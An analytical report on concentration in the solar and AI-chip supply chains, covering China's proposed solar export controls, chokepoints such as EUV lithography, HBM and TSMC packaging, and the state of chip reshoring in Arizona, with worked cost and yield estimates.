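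On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 12 solar technologies to the country's export control list. The draft, which also covers AI and biomedicine, would ban exports of the technology for some thin wafers, large-scale fluidised-bed polysilicon plants (which grow silicon on small beads), and cells that use perovskite, an emerging material, alone or on top of silicon. Companies would need permission to export the technology for TOPCon and two other advanced types of silicon cell.

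A factory built today could do without most of the banned technologies. A polysilicon plant can still use the older Siemens process, although it costs more and uses more electricity. The permission requirement is more serious for plants under construction, because TOPCon is a standard choice for new silicon cell lines. *Beyond Solar Panels* (2026) explains that the controls would not cover finished panels or technologies below certain performance thresholds. A country could therefore keep buying Chinese panels, but it would find it harder to build factories that might replace those imports.

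The ministries justify the controls by pointing to the growing use of solar technology in aerospace and defence. Chinese experts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, stressed that companies could still export the restricted technologies if they followed the rules. Analysts told Reuters they thought Beijing's earlier curbs on sales to India were meant to preserve China's dominance.

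Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted them since. But exporters have had to register some technology transfers since the day the draft came out, so Beijing can already see the buyers and sellers in those deals and what is being sold.

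The controls will probably affect India first, because its approved list for wafers depends on plants that mostly do not exist yet. The rating agency India Ratings expects companies moving into ingots and wafers to face delays or higher costs, especially those just starting to invest, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (2026). Companies that already have their machines are in a better position.

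Controls on machines and know-how cause harm by lengthening replacement time. The country in the earlier example needed two years to build its own plant and lost 15 months of output when its main supplier stopped. If a lack of Chinese machines stretched construction to four years, the country would lose 33 months of output, even though it bought the same amount from China as before.

An export ban would hurt China too. Overcapacity has left Chinese machine makers with few customers at home, so they probably need the foreign orders. A long ban would also give the European, American and Japanese companies that used to lead the equipment market a reason to return. Rebuilding that industry would take years, and until then a new wafer plant outside China will usually need Chinese machines.

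## Where is the AI hardware supply chain most concentrated?

A country that builds a solar wafer plant will probably have to buy its machines from China, whereas the machines that make AI chips come mostly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) scores countries from 0 to 4 according to their share of each part of the industry. In semiconductors, China scored 0.6, the United States 0.7, and a group of US partners that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union 2.5. In critical raw materials, China scored 3.0, while the United States and its partners together scored 0.3.

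Those scores average over many products. A chokepoint is usually much narrower, often one product from one or two companies.

### EUV machines

ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and its most advanced ones cost roughly 380 million dollars each, according to *The myth of AI sovereignty*, a World Economic Forum opinion article. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of what the next-best machines use, so it can print much finer patterns. But almost every material absorbs it, including air and lens glass, so the machine has to work in a near vacuum and steer the light with mirrors.

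No lamp can produce EUV light. ASML's *Our business strategy* explains that the machine instead fires laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second. The laser flattens each droplet and then turns it into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, which emits a burst of EUV light.

An ordinary polished surface reflects hardly any of it. The German optics company Zeiss builds the mirrors from more than 100 thin layers, spaced so that the faint reflections from all of them add up. Even so, a good mirror of this kind returns only about 70 per cent of the light. If the light bounces off 11 mirrors between the plasma and the wafer, the share that arrives is

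$$0.7^{11} \approx 0.02,$$

or 2 per cent. The source therefore has to be extremely powerful, or the machine prints too few wafers an hour to pay for itself. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt. The company had already been working on EUV for about a decade, and it took until 2018 to reach the 250 watts that chip makers needed for volume production.

A newcomer would at least know that the method works, which ASML did not know when it started. It would also have to find its own suppliers. ASML buys about 80 per cent of the materials for its machines from other companies, and its *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers. The two most important are Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf, which the World Economic Forum article calls irreplaceable. An essay on longform.social quotes ASML as acknowledging that it could not carry on its business if Zeiss failed to maintain or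 expand production. Ten years seems a fair guess for developing a replacement, and it could easily take longer.

ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, although it plans to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, and some customers have asked about orders for 2030 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Zeiss is expanding in Germany to increase the supply of EUV optics, which *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) describes as a critical constraint on ASML's output.

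Still, if sales of new machines stopped, the existing ones could keep running, just as a solar factory can run without new equipment. Losing servicing would do damage much sooner. ASML keeps engineers close to its customers around the clock, and they solve about 95 per cent of problems locally. Without those engineers and spare parts, a fab's machines would probably fail one after another within months.

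### Leading-edge fabs

According to the research group Epoch AI, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in an accelerator. Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. They can buy the same machines as TSMC, so TSMC's lead comes largely from its higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

Yield is especially important for accelerators because their dies are so large. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with $D$ defects per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area $A$ has none is

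$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

A phone processor has an area of about 1 square centimetre, and a large accelerator die about 8. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of the phone chips work and 45 per cent of the accelerator dies. At 0.3, 74 per cent of the phone chips work but only 9 per cent of the accelerator dies. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty part of a die and selling the rest. A foundry can still be good enough to make phone chips but far from good enough to make accelerators, and it reduces defects mainly by processing many wafers.

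A customer cannot send the same design to another foundry, because each foundry's process has its own design rules. Engineers have to lay the chip out again, make new masks and test the result, which usually takes more than a year. Building a new fab and reaching a good yield takes perhaps three to five years.

The dependence on TSMC is a little less severe for AI than the 90 per cent suggests. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which design most of the accelerators outside China, used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic output in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. If TSMC lost a fifth of its capacity, accelerator designers could outbid phone makers for what was left.

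That cushion is shrinking because Nvidia's Rubin processors use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and compete with phone chips for the same production lines. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity were both in short supply in September.

### High-bandwidth memory

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the American company Micron has the other 15, according to Goujon and colleagues. Dividing the market by company headquarters overstates America's position, because Micron has made its HBM largely in Asia.

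An HBM stack is hard to make because the maker has to get many delicate steps right in a row. The maker grinds ordinary memory chips thinner than a human hair, etches thousands of tiny vertical holes through them, and fills the holes with copper so that signals can pass straight up and down. It then joins 8, 12 or more of these chips on top of a base chip. Thin silicon bends when it heats up, and heat from the chips in the middle has to escape through the others.

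One bad joint can ruin a stack of chips, since nobody can take the stack apart to replace one. If each of $n$ layers succeeds with probability $y$, the stack works with probability $y^n$. With 12 layers, 89 per cent of stacks work if the success rate per layer is 99 per cent, but only 54 per cent work if it is 95 per cent. Small differences between manufacturers in the success rate per layer therefore become large differences in how many stacks they can sell.

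The accelerator designer then has to approve the stack, which it tests with its own processor at full speed and full heat. If the stack fails, the supplier has to change its process. Samsung, which had led the memory industry for decades, spent more than a year trying to pass Nvidia's tests for one generation of HBM. A company new to HBM should expect approval to take at least two or three years.

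HBM has lately been the scarcest part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and that analysts expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. The newest memory chips need EUV lithography, so limits on the supply of EUV machines can also limit the supply of memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

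### Advanced packaging

TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging for AI chips, a manager at the Taiwanese equipment supplier C Sun told Domino Theory. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with American-made dies being flown to Taiwan for packaging.

TSMC's CoWoS process mounts the chips on a shared interposer, a thin slice of silicon, because an ordinary circuit board cannot fit enough connections between them. The factory has to line up tens of thousands of microscopic solder joints, then mount the assembly on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that links it to the server. Silicon and substrate expand by different amounts when they warm up, so a large package tends to warp and crack its joints.

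Yield protects the established supplier in packaging even more than in HBM. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026) puts TSMC's packaging yield above 98 per cent. Packaging accounts for about 15 per cent of what designers spend on components, and a failed package usually wastes the other 85 per cent too. If the components of one accelerator, including the packaging, cost 100 dollars, each working accelerator costs $100/0.98 \approx 102$ dollars at a 98 per cent yield. Even if a newcomer with an 80 per cent yield packaged the chips for free, each working accelerator would cost $85/0.8 \approx 106$ dollars. The newcomer could win customers only by paying for the chips it spoiled, or when TSMC had no spare capacity.

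TSMC's suppliers add to the delay. Konrad Young, a former TSMC executive quoted by Domino Theory, expects these mostly small firms to struggle abroad more than TSMC does.

TSMC can expand its CoWoS packaging capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk that capacity will nearly triple from there, with waits of seven to nine months or more for the machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the wait at eight months. A rival would probably need two years or more to learn to run the machines at a 98 per cent yield and get a customer to approve the result, whereas it could catch up in about a year if equipment were the main obstacle.

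TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites the research firm TrendForce, which expected the gap between demand and supply in packaging to narrow from about 20 per cent in early 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year. Chen still found CoWoS in short supply in September, which is compatible with that forecast because a 10 per cent gap still leaves some customers without chips.

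Chip packagers also depend on a group of suppliers little known outside the industry. The insulating film in most high-end substrates comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. Another Japanese company, Nitto Boseki, dominates the best grades of the glass cloth that stiffens a substrate, which has to expand very little when heated. Substrate makers such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan depend on both. Other firms can make similar materials, but a substitute that expands slightly more could warp the package, so chip companies test new materials for a long time before accepting them.

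### Software, photoresists and minerals

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the world's chip design software. The first two are American, and Siemens's design software business is largely American too. A rival would need many years to match them, because their programs contain detailed models of each foundry's process. Losing access to this software would take a long time to affect production, because TSMC could keep making an existing accelerator as long as there was demand, while work on its successor slowed or stopped.

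A cut in the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, would do damage much sooner. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu make most of the advanced grades. EUV resist is especially difficult to make because each particle of EUV light carries about 14 times as much energy as one in older machines, so the same dose contains far fewer particles. Random gaps in where they land can break a line in the pattern. Fabs adjust their process to a particular resist, and switching to another may take a year or more. They also cannot stockpile years of supply, because resists deteriorate.

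China's strength is in minerals. Goujon and colleagues cite an IEA analysis in which China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. But an AI data centre uses each of these minerals differently.

* **Gallium** goes into some power-supply chips and into lasers for optical links. It is a by-product of aluminium refining, and China produces nearly all of the world's primary supply. An accelerator's main dies are silicon, so a gallium shortage would hit the equipment around them first.
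* **Germanium** goes into the cores of optical fibres. Goujon and colleagues put China's share of production at about 79 per cent, and point out that a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than a conventional one. Small producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium could grow if buyers guaranteed them a market.
* **Rare earths** go into powerful magnets, including those in chip-making machines. China refines nearly all of the dysprosium and terbium that help such magnets work when hot. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years.

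The quantities of rare earths needed are small enough to stockpile. According to its annual report, ASML began preparing for Chinese rare-earth controls in early 2024, with a focus on magnets, and had seen no material effect on its customers. ASML has the money to plan ahead, but a small supplier of pumps or motors might have no such stock.

### Polysilicon for chips and for solar panels

Chip makers need polysilicon about a thousand times purer than solar manufacturers do. ITIF's *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material* gives typical figures of one impurity per billion atoms for solar and one per trillion for chips. The main producers of the purer grade are in the United States, Germany and Japan. They include Hemlock and Wacker, which also make polysilicon for solar panels.

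Solar accounts for at least 95 per cent of the polysilicon market, and ITIF argues that a plant has to sell to both the solar and chip industries to stay in business. The reason is its fixed costs. Suppose a plant spends 160 million dollars a year on buildings, equipment and staff, and makes 15,000 tonnes for solar and 5,000 tonnes for chips. Its fixed costs are 8 dollars per kilogram. If it loses its solar customers and makes only the 5,000 tonnes for chips, they rise to 32 dollars per kilogram.

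Chinese producers have been selling solar polysilicon for about a dollar a kilogram less than it costs them to make. ITIF blames low prices for REC Silicon's decision to stop making polysilicon in Montana and Washington, and Wacker's Tennessee plant may stop too. Chip makers also need polysilicon, so a glut of solar panels can close factories they rely on.

Chip makers could easily afford to keep polysilicon plants from closing. A standard chip wafer weighs about 130 grams. If making one takes 300 grams of polysilicon, paying an extra 24 dollars per kilogram would add about 7 dollars to the cost of the wafer, and TSMC charges more than 10,000 dollars for a finished leading-edge wafer. But chip makers may not offer the higher price until a plant has already closed. They would then have to rely on fewer plants and spend a long time approving new material, possibly from Chinese producers, which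 are trying to move into the purer grade. Stocks of polysilicon and blank wafers would give them some time.

ITIF also identifies a chokepoint inside the United States. Most of the very pure quartz that the silicon industry needs comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

### Power equipment for data centres

*America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, uses customs data to trace where equipment for American data centres comes from. The trade figures are official, but the coalition campaigns for tariffs, so its conclusions need some care.

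China's direct share of American transformer imports fell from about 27 per cent in 2020 to 10 per cent in 2025. Over that period, Chinese exports to Vietnam in this customs category grew by 1.5 billion dollars, and Vietnamese exports to the United States by 1.4 billion. The coalition takes the similar increases as a sign that Chinese transformers reach America through Vietnam. That may be right, and solar companies did much the same. But the category also covers power supplies and chargers, which Vietnam's large electronics industry makes and uses in quantity, so similar totals cannot show whether the same goods crossed both borders. In Thailand, exports to the United States grew by more than twice as much as imports from China, which suggests that Thai factories did much of the manufacturing.

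Figures for the whole category also don't show what happened to the largest units, which data centres and utilities need most. American utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. Buyers waited 24 to 30 months for a high-power transformer before 2020, and now wait up to five years. Crusoe, which is building a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power stations.

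Mexico supplies 40 per cent of America's imported switchgear, the equipment that distributes power safely through a building. China sends Mexico very little finished switchgear, so Mexican factories must be making it themselves. Their switchgear may still contain Chinese components, which the coalition did not count.

Batteries are the clearest case of dependence on China. China supplied 59 per cent of American lithium-ion battery imports in 2025 and makes 99 per cent of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type that data centres and grid operators increasingly choose. By early 2026, American factories could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year but make only 20 gigawatt-hours of cells. At that time, no company outside China produced the cathode material on a large scale. American solar manufacturing has similar gaps.

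A data centre that already has power could keep running without these batteries. Operators use them to store electricity for peak hours, which can get a new site connected to the grid sooner. Most backup systems in American data centres still use lead-acid batteries, which also depend on China because they need antimony.

Some data centres generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Three companies, GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan, make most large gas turbines. Their order books are long, so a company that turns to gas because it cannot get a transformer may also have to wait for a turbine.

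The coalition puts electrical equipment at less than 10 per cent of a data centre's construction cost. By April 2026, almost half of the American data centres planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. Shortages of this equipment, which arose without any embargo, were among the main causes.

### Shares and replacement times

In the table, the eight years for a rare-earth mine and the five-year wait for transformers are published figures. The other times are rough estimates, based mostly on how long existing suppliers took, and some could be wrong by a factor of two.

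| Input | Main suppliers | Share | Time to replace | First effect of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with Zeiss and Trumpf | 100% | 10 years or more | Fabs stop expanding |
| Leading-edge chips | TSMC | about 90% | 3 to 5 years | New accelerators stop after about 4 months |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung | about 85% | 2 to 3 years | New accelerators stop after 2 months, plus stocks |
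| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | 2 years or more | New accelerators stop after about 2 months |
| Substrate film and glass cloth | Ajinomoto, Nitto Boseki | most of the best grades | 1 to 3 years | Packaging stops when stocks run out |
| Advanced photoresists | Japanese companies | most | 1 to 2 years | Fabs stop when stocks run out |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | most | 10 years or more | New designs slow down |
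| Chip-grade polysilicon | Companies in the US, Germany and Japan | most | 2 to 4 years | Wafer supply falls after stocks run out |
| Gallium | China | nearly all primary output | 1 to 3 years | Shortage of power chips and lasers |
| Germanium | China | about 79% | several years | Shortage of optical fibre |
| Rare earths for magnets | China | nearly all refining of dysprosium and terbium | about 8 years for a mine | Delays in making machines |
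| Large transformers | Several countries | 10% of US transformer imports come directly from China | up to 5 years' wait | New data centres open late |
| Battery cathode material | China | 99% for lithium iron phosphate | several years | Storage becomes scarce |

### Which cut would stop new accelerators soonest

How soon a supply cut reduces accelerator shipments depends largely on which manufacturing step it affects. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make an accelerator's logic dies roughly 16 weeks before it ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. The memory has to arrive before packaging begins. If TSMC stopped taking new packaging work tomorrow, accelerators already in progress would keep shipments going for about two months. If it stopped making dies but kept packaging, shipments would continue for about four months.

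Losing advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would stop production of new accelerators sooner than losing any other stage. Accelerator designers also have almost no other buyers to outbid for either one. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four large designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and of its capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process. A later Epoch AI article put their share of CoWoS at 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC had expanded. Losing a fifth of either supply would therefore cut production of new accelerators by nearly a fifth, at least until designers found a way to use less memory in each one.

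Leading-edge fabrication ranks third, but its loss would last longer. The earlier formula for lost output gives a rough comparison with packaging. If other companies could cover a tenth of demand at either stage, and packaging took two years to replace and fabrication four, a packaging cut would mean losing $0.9 \times 24 - 2 \approx 20$ months of output, and a fabrication cut would mean losing $0.9 \times 48 - 4 \approx 39$ months.

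TSMC does most of its leading-edge fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, so a blockade or a large earthquake could easily halt both at once. A blockade would also trap the accelerators waiting to ship, eliminating the two months' grace. SK Hynix buys the base chip for its newest memory stacks from TSMC, so a crisis in Taiwan could also disrupt South Korea's HBM production.

A cut in the supply of packaging, HBM or leading-edge fabrication would likely stop production of new accelerators long before a cut in new EUV machines, design software or most minerals, because installed machines would keep working and minerals are easy to store. It is much less certain whether a packaging cut or an HBM cut would stop production first. That depends on how much HBM Nvidia and its rivals have in stock, which they don't report separately. Epoch AI had to assume that HBM made up most of the raw materials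 these companies reported. If they hold three months' supply, an HBM cut would stop production well after a packaging cut.

The biggest uncertainty is about the cheap inputs. Nobody outside the companies knows how many weeks of glass cloth, substrate film or photoresist they hold, or how many other materials come from a single factory. If a substrate maker has only a few weeks of glass cloth, losing its supplier could stop packaging almost as quickly as losing TSMC's packaging plants.

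## How much of the AI chip supply chain has moved to the United States?

TSMC now makes accelerator dies, one of the hardest parts of the supply chain to replace, at a factory near Phoenix, Arizona, that has been producing chips in volume since late 2024. But in mid-2026 the dies it made for Nvidia were still flown to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and losing that stage would be among the first disruptions to stop production of new accelerators.

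### Grants, shares and tariffs

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside 39 billion dollars for chip factories, and TSMC's share was 6.6 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. The Act also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of what a company spends on a chip plant and its machines, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in July 2025. For a big investor, the credit matters more than the grant. On 20 billion dollars of eligible spending it pays 7 billion, more than TSMC's whole award. By law, the credit covers only plants whose construction starts by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, four weeks before that deadline.

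The government also became a shareholder in Intel in August 2025, when it took about 10 per cent of the company for 8.9 billion dollars, most of it grant money that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act but not yet received. Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge logic chips, so the stake helps to keep an alternative to TSMC in business, but it doesn't bring Intel customers. Asked about government-backed rivals on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that money was nice to have but that switching to another chip maker takes about five years.

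Tariffs have so far had little effect on AI hardware. In January 2026 the government put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow band of advanced logic chips, defined by performance and memory bandwidth to include AI accelerators but exclude laptops. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions, one of which covers chips for American data centres, the main buyers of accelerators. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, importers paid almost none of the duty on the 143.2 billion dollars' worth of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

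The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby for technology companies, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy 90 billion dollars a year and 243,000 jobs. That estimate is probably too high, since the association's members would pay the duty, but the association is right that doing so would cause economic harm. Solar tariffs pushed buyers towards panels from elsewhere, but Nvidia's customers have no American-packaged accelerator to switch to, so for now a duty would mostly make data centres more expensive.

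An expected duty can still influence where companies build. According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay the planned wider chip tariffs and that others should expect to pay them.

The United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal in January 2026. According to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, it includes 250 billion dollars of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another 250 billion to bring over other parts of the chip supply chain. Under the terms published that month, a Taiwanese company building an American fab could import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its American capacity afterwards. A company that used its full allowance after construction would make $1/(1+1.5) = 40$ per cent of its American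 supply in the United States and import the rest, so the negotiators evidently expected most chips to keep coming from Taiwan.

In July the United States put a separate 10 per cent duty on certain Taiwanese goods. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the final rate would depend on an American investigation into alleged excess capacity in Taiwan's factories (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026).

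### One accelerator's journey

The two large dies in Nvidia's Blackwell processor, the generation before Rubin, can come from TSMC's first Arizona fab, which uses a 4-nanometre process. The processor's high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from SK Hynix in South Korea, and TSMC packages the dies and memory together in Taiwan.

Server makers then build the accelerators into servers. Much of this assembly takes place in Taiwan and Mexico, and some is moving to Texas. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would assemble AI computers in Houston and Wistron would do so in Fort Worth, both starting around mid-2026. A server assembled in Houston may contain dies made in Phoenix that were shipped across the Pacific and back.

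The share of the work done in the United States matters more than freight costs, which are small relative to the chips' value. Memory and packaging account for about 78 per cent of spending on AI chip components, according to Epoch AI. That leaves at most 22 per cent for logic dies, the only major component of a Blackwell chip that Arizona supplies. Chip design was already American before these programmes began.

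Trade statistics can also mislead in the opposite direction from solar. When the finished accelerator comes back from Taiwan, customs officers record its full value as an import, including the value of dies made in Phoenix.

### Packaging and memory plants

TSMC has not started packaging accelerators in the United States. It began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and has given no opening date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The plant may not at first do the kind of packaging accelerators need. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025) reported in June 2025 that the plant was expected to concentrate on SoIC, which stacks chips directly on top of each other, while CoWoS stayed in Taiwan. TSMC may have changed the plan since.

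The quicker route to packaging chips in Arizona is probably Amkor, an American packaging company with most of its factories in Asia. Chen (2026) reports in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging in the state. According to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026), TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor, so a customer could have its dies made and packaged in Arizona without relying on TSMC's own packaging plant.

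Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, mainly for its own processors. Its method, called EMIB, links chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, whereas TSMC's CoWoS uses a layer underneath all the chips. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that a newer version of EMIB was attracting customers. Wei said he welcomed it because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. An accelerator designed for CoWoS can't move to Intel unless its designer lays out the package again and tests it, so EMIB is more an option for future products than a backup for current ones.

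The table lists the planned packaging and memory plants. Amkor, SK Hynix and Micron gave their dates in 2024 and 2025, and some may have changed since.

| Company | Place | Work | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Idaho | Memory wafers | mid-2027 |
| Amkor | Arizona | Advanced packaging | early 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Indiana | Stacking high-bandwidth memory | second half of 2028 |
| TSMC | Arizona | Advanced packaging | no public date |
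| Micron | New York | Memory wafers | about 2030 |

SK Hynix plans to stack chips in Indiana from wafers that it makes in South Korea. The plant would have to stop if those wafers stopped arriving, as an American solar panel plant would. Micron's Idaho fab will make memory chips, but Micron is the smallest of the three suppliers and planned to add high-bandwidth memory packaging in the United States only later. American memory will therefore depend on either Korean wafers or Asian packaging for several years.

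### What Arizona makes, and at what cost

Apple is the Arizona fab's largest customer and expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, for phones, tablets, watches and other products. If each chip were about 1 square centimetre, a wafer would yield close to 600 good ones, and Apple's order would take about 170,000 wafers a year. At the yields used earlier, the same wafers could produce roughly 5 million large accelerator dies, enough for 2.5 million Blackwells, or 25 data centres with 100,000 each. Some of Apple's chips are much smaller than a phone processor, so the real figure could be half that. Even half would be a large supply of dies, and the United States has nowhere to package them.

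Early doubts about whether American workers could run such a fab have not held up. Noahpinion's *Yes, reshoring American industry is possible*, a blog post from around the start of 2025, reported that Arizona's yields matched or exceeded Taiwan's. Wei was a little more cautious a year later, telling investors that key measures in Arizona were approaching the level in Taiwan, according to Wang and Kuo in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*. Both reports are encouraging, although a phone chip's yield is a weaker guide to the yield of a die eight times as large.

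Noahpinion put the extra cost of American chips at around 30 per cent, but TSMC's margins are wide enough that this isn't a serious handicap. The company's gross margin was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so a wafer that sells for 100 dollars costs it about 32 dollars to make. An extra 30 per cent adds about 10 dollars, which a price rise of about 10 per cent would cover. TrendForce reported in 2025 that prices at the American fabs might rise by more than that. Logic dies are at most 22 per cent of component spending, so a 10 per cent rise adds about 2 per cent to the cost of an accelerator's components, which buyers who are waiting months for accelerators would hardly notice.

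TSMC's Arizona subsidiary has had weaker financial results so far. It lost about 14 billion Taiwan dollars (some 440 million US dollars) in 2024. It made a profit in 2025, but earnings were uneven, at about 4 billion Taiwan dollars in the second quarter and almost nothing in the third. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026.

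TSMC expects its overseas fabs, which include plants in Japan and Germany, to lower its overall gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. If the overseas fabs bring in a share $f$ of sales, the loss is

$$\text{dilution} = f\,(m_{\text{Taiwan}} - m_{\text{overseas}}),$$

where $m$ is the gross margin in each place. TSMC doesn't publish $f$ in this form. If it were a tenth, a loss of 2.5 points would mean an overseas margin of about 45 per cent against 70 per cent in Taiwan. Higher running costs alone would explain a gap of only about 10 points. The rest would have to come from somewhere else, most likely from new fabs that pay for machines before they can fill them. A 45 per cent margin would still be comfortable for most manufacturers, which suggests that TSMC can afford to stay in Arizona without permanent subsidies. Whether it would have gone there without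 them is another matter.

### Two to five years behind

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes Blackwell dies, but Rubin, the current generation, needs a 3-nanometre process that TSMC does not yet offer at any American plant. The table compares when each process started volume production in Taiwan with its actual or planned start in Arizona.

| Process | Taiwan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | late 2024 |
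| 3 nm | end of 2022 | third quarter of 2027 |
| 2 nm | late 2025 | by the end of the decade |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | no date |

TSMC has been moving its schedule forward. Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, reports that the third-quarter date for 3-nanometre chips is earlier than TSMC first planned. Chen expected machines to start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. If that fab then takes about as long as the second to begin production, Arizona could start making 2-nanometre chips in the second half of 2028, three years after Taiwan.

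Arizona is unlikely to catch up completely. Engineers develop each new process in Taiwan and work out its problems there before copying it abroad, and Taiwanese officials have said that TSMC may only take processes abroad that are two generations behind its newest. AI chip designers usually want the newest process, so the American fabs will tend to make last generation's accelerators. Those are still very useful, and a country that could make only Blackwells would be far better off than one that could make no AI accelerators.

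TSMC has committed a total of 265 billion dollars to Arizona, a figure it repeated after President Trump said 365 billion at the December ceremony. According to NIST, the money is meant to pay for 12 plants, including both fabs and packaging plants. But Wei declined to give a schedule for the latest 100 billion, saying it would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC plans to spend 60 to 64 billion dollars on plant and equipment worldwide in 2026. If a third of that went to Arizona every year, the 265 billion would take about 13 years to spend. TSMC expects its spending to keep growing, so it may take less time, but 12 working plants by 2030 looks very unlikely.

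TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad, according to Zhang. Taiwan's share of the company's capacity will fall slowly even if every American project succeeds.

### What stays abroad

Even if every planned American plant were running, the country would still import its EUV machines from the Netherlands and many of its chip materials from Japan. Building fabs in Arizona changes where a shortage would do damage, but not how long it would take to replace these suppliers.

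Some smaller suppliers are following TSMC. Gudeng, a Taiwanese company that makes containers and other equipment for handling wafers and packages, opened a plant in Arizona in October (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC supplier Gudeng launches operations at Arizona plant* (2026)). Konrad Young, the former TSMC executive, expected firms of this kind to struggle abroad. One opening shows that the move is possible, but not that he was wrong.

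Trained staff take longer to bring over than machines. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its Phoenix sites to eventually employ more than 18,000 people. Young called the shortage of trained staff TSMC's biggest operational problem in Arizona, and partly blamed it on American engineers' habit of asking why they should follow an instruction. The good yields cast some doubt on that explanation, but the shortage itself is more plausible, because a new fab needs thousands of people who have run one before, and most of them live in Taiwan. TSMC also plans a research centre in Arizona. Developing a new process there, rather than only adapting Taiwanese ones, would be a bigger change than adding another fab.

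### Is this successful reshoring?

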